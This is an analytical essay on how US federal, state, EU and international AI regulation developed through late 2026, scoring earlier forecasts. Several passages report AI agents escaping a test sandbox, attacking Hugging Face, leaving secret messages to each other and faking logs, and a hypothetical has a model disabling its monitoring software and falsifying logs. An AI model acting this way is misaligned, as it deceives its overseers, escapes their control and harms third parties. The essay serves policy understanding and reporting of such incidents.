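The forum essay *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* celebrated the FRONTIER Act's progress from draft to bill in seven weeks. The next stage was slower. The House referred the bill to committee on the day its sponsors introduced it, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the eleven AI bills that committees had approved had reached the House floor. In the Senate that week, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing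 leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. Hickok and Rotenberg report that more than half of voters told exit pollsters AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. This is hard to reconcile with Gallup's finding that almost nobody names AI as the country's most important problem, although the two questions differ. A voter angry about her electricity bill, for example, could truthfully say that data centres mattered to her.

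Leading Democrats began competing over AI before the new Congress met. In a letter to the two candidates for majority leader, Senator John Hickenlooper wrote that the Senate was "acting too slowly", proposed a select committee on AI, and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen, one of the candidates, answered with a plan for compulsory independent evaluations and liability for developers. Schumer, the other candidate, included household energy costs among his priorities. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argued that the party couldn't wait until 2028 to deliver.

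The obstacle is Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, estimated the day after the election that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. If every member votes, the sums are:

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 of 100 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 11 |
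| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 29 |

Hashim still expected a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models, to pass in early 2027. He thought the defeat might lead Trump to sign it. He also noted that an industry-funded political group had lost the only competitive race it entered, which should make members of Congress less afraid to vote for regulation.

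Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, drew the opposite conclusion from the same arithmetic. A bill will have to regulate lightly to get past Trump, and Londono welcomed that.

Democrats have two ways around a veto. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that they could attach AI rules to bills that Congress must pass every year. He also said that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition (*Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress*, Claims Journal, 2026). The second route depends on a warning shot. Hashim's forecast is **open**. It is unusually easy to score because he named a minimum strength and a rough deadline.

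### Does improvisation count as adaptation?

The events of 2026 fit the adaptation forecast better than anything the federal government did in 2025. Officials opposed to regulation saw what a new model could do and changed course within two months, without waiting for a disaster. Barnett had expected such demonstrations to persuade people. The Stimson Center's prediction that Trump would restore parts of Biden's order also now looks more accurate, because the Congressional Research Service found that some tasks in the June order resemble tasks in the one he revoked.

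But an adaptation forecast is about rules, and there are still hardly any. Developers can't read the framework or know which test results will lead the government to contact them. The classified tests measure hacking ability, so a model could be excellent at designing pathogens or hiding its aims without becoming a covered model. The arrangement also depends on one administration's willingness to threaten companies, and the next could drop it as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's order.

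For federal policy up to December 2026, the neglect forecast has **failed** and the adaptation forecast has **partly held**, because growing capabilities prompted government action but rules did not tighten steadily. The inadequacy forecast has **held** so far. Officials' improvisation is some evidence that they can act quickly when frightened, but stronger evidence that they had no procedure prepared for doing so, three years after the White House first asked companies to report their largest training runs.

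## State laws on frontier AI

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, but California, New York and Illinois have. California's legislature passed the first bill in August 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The veto seemed to support the forecast that politicians would give way when the industry objected. Two years later all three states had frontier laws, though none of these laws granted all the powers in the vetoed bill.

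### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million. A developer had to:

1. Protect the model's weights from theft, and publish a safety plan before training began.
2. Be able to shut down every copy of the model that it controlled.
3. Test whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage to infrastructure, and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable.
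4. Hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2026.
5. Report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. These included cases where a model acted on its own or its controls failed in a way that raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt.

The attorney general could sue a developer whose violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For the cheapest model covered, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million.

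Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill and called it the bare minimum for effective regulation. Opponents predicted that it would damage California's economy. OpenAI told Wiener that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. Other critics expected developers to stop publishing open models, because they could not fulfill the bill's shutdown duty for copies that other people had downloaded. Legislators had partly met this objection by limiting the duty to copies under the developer's control.

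Eight of California's members of Congress also asked Newsom to veto the bill. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", and some technology executives called those concerns science fiction.

Critics also had a more technical objection, that a fixed threshold would become obsolete. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, they feared the threshold might come to cover routine models while missing smaller ones that more efficient training had made dangerous.

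Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his warning that covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. But he wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe to act, and he asked a group of academics to help design something better.

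Wiener said the veto meant that companies building an extremely powerful technology faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers. In June 2025, forecasters were still unsure whether California would pass a safety bill that year.

### From one veto to three laws

The academics published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that same month. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies choose and disclose their own safety practices and the government checks the disclosures. In July, Wiener rewrote a smaller bill, SB 53, to follow the report, as his office explained in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto.

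SB 53 does not require audits or a shutdown capability, and it does not ban the release of an unreasonably dangerous model. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators weakened the bill after industry lobbying, and ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* noted that they cut the fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The law counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

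SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, although Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest models. He could reasonably accept the threshold the second time, because covering the wrong company does less harm when the company only has to publish documents. But SB 53 still leaves out small models, even if they can be just as dangerous.

MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, predicted that Newsom's signing of SB 53 would give New York Governor Kathy Hochul political cover to sign the RAISE Act, and she signed it that December. The version legislators had passed was stricter than SB 53. It barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $30 million. Hochul agreed to sign only if they would amend it, and the amendments of March 2026 brought it close to SB 53.

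Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). This restored one of the main parts of SB 1047. A covered developer also may not build or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee (clause quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2026).

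| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025; amended March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Large developers | Over 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Nearly identical | Nearly identical |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model | Similar | Similar, plus a yearly independent audit |
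| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Higher for repeat violations |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

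Published accounts disagree about some of these dates. New York's original bill would have taken effect 90 days after signing, but DLA Piper gives 1 January 2027 for the amended law. DLA Piper mentions a later start in Illinois only for the audits, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the duty to have a framework is also delayed until 2028. The law firm Latham & Watkins dates the Illinois signing to 7 July, but Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reported from the ceremony on 6 July.

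The laws are alike enough that a company can mostly comply with all three at once. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI endorsed them as the basis for a national standard and called the process "reverse federalism". The accounting firm KPMG (2026) thought the laws might become a de facto national standard but warned that the federal government might still try to override them.

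### One incident under three laws

Suppose a large developer is using its newest model for ordinary programming. At 9 a.m. on February 1, 2028, engineers find that the model has switched off the software that monitors it and falsified its logs. They conclude that this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Nobody has been hurt, and the laws have not changed since 2026.

- **New York:** The company must tell the new office in the Department of Financial Services by 9 a.m. on 4 February.
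- **Illinois:** It has the same 72 hours to tell the emergency management agency and the attorney general, according to a summary of the bill by Particle News.
- **California:** It has until 16 February to tell the Office of Emergency Services. The state's public records law does not cover the report, so ordinary Californians may never see it.

If the model had also gained access to a hospital's equipment and someone might die, California would require the company to report this to the authorities within 24 hours, according to the California Assembly's (2025) analysis of SB 53. Illinois would also require the company to notify law enforcement.

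If the model had done the same thing during a test designed to provoke it, California would not require a report unless the incident caused injury or a catastrophe. This exception is sensible because companies run such tests to find bad behaviour, and having to report every result to an emergency agency could discourage them. But the exception also gives companies a reason to describe an incident as part of a test.

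### The law's first real incident

In July 2026, during the first year of California's SB 53, OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face. The law did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

Nobody had been injured, and the damage was far below SB 53's $1 billion threshold for catastrophe. The remaining question is whether the agents' deception made the incident reportable. The law covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, except in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". An independent investigation by METR found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their logs. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, so a lawyer could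 argue that the exception did not apply. The state read the law more narrowly. Its emergency office said lawmakers had not meant every cybersecurity incident at an AI company to be reportable.

Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill's text supports him, because it could apply even if no one was hurt. The bill might not have prevented the attack, although an auditor might have noticed the weak test environment. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed the bill, told Mission Local that they had no regrets. Khanna said such rules should be made at the federal level.

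### Enforcement and whistleblowers

SB 53 requires companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Previously, nobody could fine a company for ignoring its own policy. In February 2026, the Midas Project used this requirement to make the first public allegation that a company had violated the law, in a complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied breaking the law, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because the law requires so little. A company can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it later.

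That freedom may encourage companies to make vaguer promises, since breaking a precise one can now lead to a fine. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned such promises, KQED reported. There is no evidence that the law was among Anthropic's reasons, but it did not stop companies from withdrawing the promises that mattered most.

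The frameworks are public, but it is hard to tell whether companies follow them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Incident reports are confidential, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027.

Employees could reveal what companies leave out, but critics say that SB 53 protects too few of them. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) describes late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. The law mainly protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A contractor, or an engineer in another department who notices something alarming, may be unprotected. Those who qualify can sue an employer that retaliates and recover their legal fees.

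On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from both OpenAI's foundation and its company, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It would have to prove 400 violations against one of these defendants to match a single maximum fine under SB 53. But the older laws also let a judge order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits.

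OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified, and pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards it had produced since the attack (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The complaint contains the best available evidence of what goes undisclosed under SB 53. OpenAI told Bonta's investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. Some of the others may have been trivial, and Bonta complains that OpenAI would not give him the details. He learned the total through an investigation that included a subpoena in September, and the public learned it from the lawsuit. A transparency law that worked well would have given the state at least a rough count without an investigation or a lawsuit.

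### What outside reviewers made of the law

Free-market critics of AI regulation have responded fairly favorably to these laws. AEI, which opposes special liability rules for AI, reviewed all three in John Bailey's report *Regulating the Frontier* (22 October 2026). The report calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This suggests that the main controversy over SB 1047 was about liability and government control more than about whether companies should disclose their plans.

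The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published on 10 November 2026 with Scott Singer as lead writer, gives the fullest defence of SB 53. It starts from the problem that regulating early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting for evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report presents SB 53 as a way to produce that evidence sooner. Whether it does depends largely on decisions the statute leaves to officials, such as how detailed a framework must be and which incident reports need attention first.

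The report also acknowledges that California needs more capacity to evaluate models, more information about serious incidents and a response to AI that automates AI research. Several contributors have since moved to organisations affected by the law. One joined the Office of Emergency Services, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, joined OpenAI. Few people have this expertise, which helps companies when a law relies on outsiders to check their work.

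### California's proposed next step

In 2026 Newsom signed two laws meant to create a supply of qualified AI assessors, though neither gives the state power to stop a model. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which would assess the safety of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

After the summer's incidents, Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September. It told agencies to implement both laws faster and asked a panel of experts to recommend changes to the state's safety rules, including ways to shut down a dangerous model. The panel's members were Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Reich complained that a frontier developer's models get less oversight than its staff cafeteria.

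The state released the recommendations on 18 November, in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They are proposals, and none of them was law by early December. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes many of them in detail:

- **Standards:** The state would set minimum safety standards for all AI companies. Independent testers would check models during training, development and use.
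- **Shutdown:** Large developers would have to show that they can switch a model off in an emergency. If a company refused to contain a dangerous system, the state could order an immediate shutdown.
- **Self-improvement:** The state could limit the use of AI to design its successors, and developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research.
- **Incidents:** Companies would have to report more kinds of incident, and the deadline for critical ones would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.
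- **Whistleblowers:** Protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

The panel also suggested that state officials might assign auditors to companies. Rif Saurous of METR had told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so they are invited back. Illinois will face the same problem in 2028, because its law lets developers choose and pay their own auditors.

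The power over self-improvement would be the most unusual. It would probably also be the hardest to use, because AI already writes most of the code at leading laboratories, and officials would have to decide when that help counts as a model building its own successor. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, described the report as including a ban, but the governor's announcement proposes only the authority to set a cap.

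A shutdown order could stop a model that runs on its developer's computers, but not copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. This objection to SB 1047's shutdown duty also applies to the new proposal, but it does not justify letting a developer keep running its own dangerous model.

Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, said companies "do not get to grade their own safety" and promised to work quickly with legislators, who could start introducing bills on 7 December (Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026)). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers instead of waiting.

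### Which forecasts held

The fear that the 2024 veto of SB 1047 would leave frontier developers without binding rules **did not come true**, since SB 53 took effect fifteen months later. The veto did delay regulation. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state policy by about two years. The delay to compulsory audits is also about two years, since SB 1047 would have required them from 2026 and Illinois will require them from 2028.

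The prediction that companies would leave California is **open**, because it was about a law that never took effect. There is no sign that companies have been leaving since SB 53, but SB 53 gives them little reason to. Supporters of regulation sometimes cite the number of leading AI companies based in the state, but that can't show whether any moved, because Newsom's office gave the same figure in June 2025 (32 of the top 50) as his earlier veto message. Leaving would also help a company less now than in 2024, because New York's law covers models that merely operate in the state. The forecast about open models is also **open**, because it too was about the law that never took effect.

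The claim that the dangers were hypothetical was wrong about loss of control, which happened within two years of the congressional letter. Nothing like the mass deaths that SB 1047 was meant to prevent has occurred.

The forecast that transparency would change companies' conduct has **partly come true**. Developers now publish frameworks that the state can enforce. But the law did not require OpenAI to report the year's best-known incident, and there is little evidence that the law changed how any company trains or tests its models.

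State policy fits the adaptation forecast better than federal policy does. California required disclosure in 2025, Illinois added audits in 2026, and California then proposed shutdown powers within months of the first large escape. But the strongest measures are still proposals, and SB 53's reporting rule did not capture the incident that prompted them. Both the adaptation and inadequacy forecasts have **partly held** for the states.

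## The EU AI Act and frontier models

The European Union had binding rules for frontier models before any American state did. The AI Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, five months before California's SB 53 took effect. But nobody could enforce the EU duties until the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained that power in August 2026, weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

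While the EU was writing the Act, critics predicted that it would not cover frontier models, that it would drive developers out of Europe or delay their products, and that it would be obsolete by the time it took effect. Its supporters predicted that other countries would copy it.

### A law about uses

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, two years before the extinction statement, when catastrophic AI risk had little place in mainstream politics. Officials were concerned about biased hiring software, facial recognition and unsafe machines. They sorted AI by its intended use, banning a few uses, setting strict rules for "high-risk" ones and leaving most others alone.

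A general-purpose model has no single intended use. Under the proposal, a firm that built a tool for sorting job applications on top of such a model would have faced the strict rules, while the model's developer would have had hardly any duties. The Future of Life Institute warned about this gap in August 2021. That November, a draft from the Council, where national governments negotiate, explicitly exempted general-purpose AI unless someone intended it for a regulated use.

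ChatGPT made that position hard to defend. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to make the developers of all large "foundation models" assess and reduce the risks. Altman had said in May that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, though he withdrew the threat within days. In June more than 150 executives warned in an open letter that innovative companies would move abroad.

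In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for these models, with no penalties at first. France had a promising developer to protect in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. If the proposal had been adopted, frontier models would not have been subject to binding rules.

Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December. All developers of general-purpose models would have some duties, and those with the most powerful models would have more. Companies could meet these duties by following a code of practice. This kept part of the three governments' idea but added fines for companies that failed to comply.

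### Was the threshold obsolete?

The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute. That is a tenth of the American states' threshold. For ordinary general-purpose models, the guidelines described in the European Commission's *General FAQ* use a threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Developers of these smaller models mainly have to document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

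When negotiators chose 10^25, GPT-4 was one of very few models above it. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30. Meanwhile, efficient training let some strong models stay below it. A common estimate of training computation is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × words or word fragments of training text

V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion word fragments. That works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek used V3 to build R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's best released reasoning model. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons, among others, discussed what DeepSeek meant for the threshold.

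Legislators expected the threshold to need updating as algorithms and hardware improved, according to Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Commission can amend the threshold, and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its panel of 60 independent scientists. The prediction that the threshold would become obsolete has **partly held**. Computation soon became a worse guide to danger, but the Act still covers the leading American models, and officials can add others.

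### Duties for models with systemic risk

A developer whose model crosses the threshold has five main duties:

1. **Notification:** It tells the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Companies allocate computing power long before a large training run, so Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* expects them to know in advance.
2. **Evaluation:** It tests the model by state-of-the-art methods, which include trying to make it misbehave.
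3. **Risk mitigation:** It assesses and reduces systemic risks from the model's development, release and use.
4. **Incident reporting:** It records serious incidents and reports them, with possible remedies, without undue delay.
5. **Security:** It protects both the model and the computers that hold it.

These duties also apply to open models. But models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

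The law doesn't explain what counts as a good evaluation or an acceptable risk. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted a Code of Practice to provide this detail, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security draws heavily on the companies' own safety frameworks. Each signatory must set out in advance which risks it would accept, and must not proceed with a model whose risks are higher. Before release, it sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the model is safe enough. It must normally also let outsiders evaluate the model.

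The Code turns "without undue delay" into deadlines for a first report:

| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the 26 companies on the first list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

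Under Article 55, a company that refuses to sign must still show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Signing is therefore more a standard way to show compliance than a voluntary promise, although each signatory still writes its own framework.

### The first months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, order companies to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

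The AI Office had been talking to developers informally for a year, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls such dialogues its "first tool of choice". The summer's incidents tested that approach. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act, according to an earlier Euractiv report linked in the outlet's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. But 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. California's law had not required a report of the attack.

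According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. It asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright.

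In September a Commission spokesman told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model had broken into three organisations during tests, had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and then sent both companies formal requests (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The questions cover the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the companies' changes to their safety practices (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

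On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had not announced a fine or recall under these powers.

An exemption for research could decide the case. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping" before they reach the market. Both companies' incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover them. But the duty to reduce risks expressly includes risks that stem from a model's "development", according to the text in RGPD's *Article 55*. Bloomberg's sources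 said the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The outcome may also depend on whether the models had already been released.

The prediction that the Act would not cover frontier models has **failed** for models on the market but is still **open** for models inside a laboratory, which can do harm even before release.

Enforcement also depends on having enough experts. Before the new powers began, Pisonero Hernández reported that about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. By comparison, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related work during its November delay alone. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the nonprofit Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In November, Pour Demain and other groups pointed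 out in an open letter that whether the strictest duties apply depends on what companies declare about themselves. A developer that understated its training computation might never appear on the AI Office's list, and the groups want the EU to be able to check these declarations.

The Act only partly fits the adaptation forecast. Legislators had set the enforcement date two years earlier, so it was luck that the powers took effect just after the first serious escapes. Still, European officials had a legal procedure ready, which American officials did not have in June. Whether the Act is too weak remains **open** until the Commission decides a hard case.

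### What the digital omnibus delayed

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the rules for both high-risk uses and general-purpose models. That November the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package to simplify EU digital law. The final version delayed the rules for high-risk uses but kept those for general-purpose models on schedule. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates.

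| Rules | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images without consent | – | 2 December 2026 |

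The delay to the high-risk rules is evidence that the EU gave way to complaints about cost and complexity, but not that it loosened its rules on catastrophic risk. The high-risk rules were also harder to start on time than the rules for frontier models. They rely on technical standards that weren't ready and on authorities in 27 countries, while a single office in Brussels supervises the few companies that make frontier models. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight countries had told the Commission who their main contact point was.

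### Products that came late

Europeans have often waited longer for AI products, but companies and regulators usually pointed to other laws:

| Product | What happened in the EU | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Unavailable in Italy for about four weeks | Data protection |
| Google's Bard, 2023 | Arrived two months after a launch in 180 other countries and territories | Data protection |
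| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that read images, 2024 | Meta did not license them to European developers | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones, 2024–2025 | Arrived about five months after the American launch | Competition rules for large platforms |

All four cases began before the Act's duties for models applied. A company might also delay a product because of the Act without saying so publicly. In June 2026 Europeans lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 for almost three weeks because of an American export directive, not the Act.

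The forecast that developers would leave the EU has **failed** so far. OpenAI stayed and signed the Code, and Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the duties began. President Macron predicted in December 2023 that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. Most of the leading developers the Act covers are foreign, but they already were in 2023. The forecast that the Act itself would delay releases is **open**, because the known delays have other explanations.

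### The Brussels effect

The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules often spread to the rest of the world. Companies may follow the European rule everywhere because keeping two versions of a product costs more, or other governments may copy the rule. In 2022 Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung of GovAI predicted that parts of the AI Act would spread in both ways.

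Frontier models fit the first kind well. Training a separate model for Europe would be extremely expensive, and a company that has tested a model for weapons risks under EU rules has no reason to repeat the tests for California. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, covers both sets of rules. Companies can more easily vary releases by country, as the delayed products show, so a company could still give Europeans a safer version or none.

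Governments have copied the Act less consistently. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, sets strict rules for high-impact uses and imposes safety duties for models above a computing threshold, though the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Brazil's Senate passed a bill with similar risk categories in December 2024. American states' frontier laws resemble the European duties, but state legislators had their own draft, SB 1047, and expert report to work from, so the resemblance doesn't prove that they copied the Act. The US federal government has adopted nothing like it.

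The Brussels effect has therefore partly held. Uuk's newsletter describes a *Financial Times* report that the EU, having failed to persuade Trump, renewed its push for a global AI pact after the Democrats won the midterms. The EU would have had less need for a pact if its officials had expected other governments to copy the Act unprompted.

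## International summits and government testing institutes

Four AI summits had failed to produce a global pact by the time the EU renewed its push for one in late 2026. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Britain and the United States used the summit to announce government institutes that would test advanced models for dangerous abilities. The British institute has since become good at measuring catastrophic risk, although later summits have mostly dropped the subject.

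### Hopes and doubts at Bletchley

Supporters hoped that Bletchley would lead to regular meetings and that governments would gradually accept binding commitments. Two weeks before the summit, Eric Schmidt and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed an international panel on AI safety modelled on the UN body that summarises climate science. They thought governments needed to agree on the facts before they could agree on rules. The forum post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* reproduced the summit's text, and one reader was pleased with the list of signatories and hoped that agreements "with teeth" would follow.

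Some sceptics expected the summit to produce only talk, while others objected to its focus. Before it began, more than 100 organisations and experts, including trade unions and human rights groups, called it a "missed opportunity", saying it concentrated on speculative dangers and left out the people AI was already affecting.

Twenty-eight governments, including those of the United States and China, signed a statement accepting that AI could do catastrophic harm (Silicon UK, *AI Safety Summit 2023*, 2023). They promised to share evidence and meet again in 2024, but did not commit to restricting any model.

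Governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report on the risks of AI, led by Yoshua Bengio. A smaller group, without China, agreed with leading companies that public bodies should test new models before release.

### How the declarations changed

| Summit | Catastrophic risk in the main text | What governments promised | Major AI powers that did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm"; problems of control | Shared research and another meeting | None |
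| Seoul, May 2024 | "Severe risks", including models that evade human oversight | To propose risk thresholds before the next summit | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Not mentioned | Cooperation on inclusive and sustainable AI | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Not mentioned | Voluntary principles in seven areas | None |

The Seoul text, a statement by ministers from 27 countries and the EU, was the most ambitious of the four. The ministers planned to define when a frontier model's risks would be severe without mitigation, and they aimed to have proposals ready for Paris. These thresholds would have been similar to the capability thresholds in company safety frameworks, but governments would have set them jointly and publicly. The Paris statement contained no such thresholds. That left the task to companies, sixteen of which had promised in Seoul to set their own.

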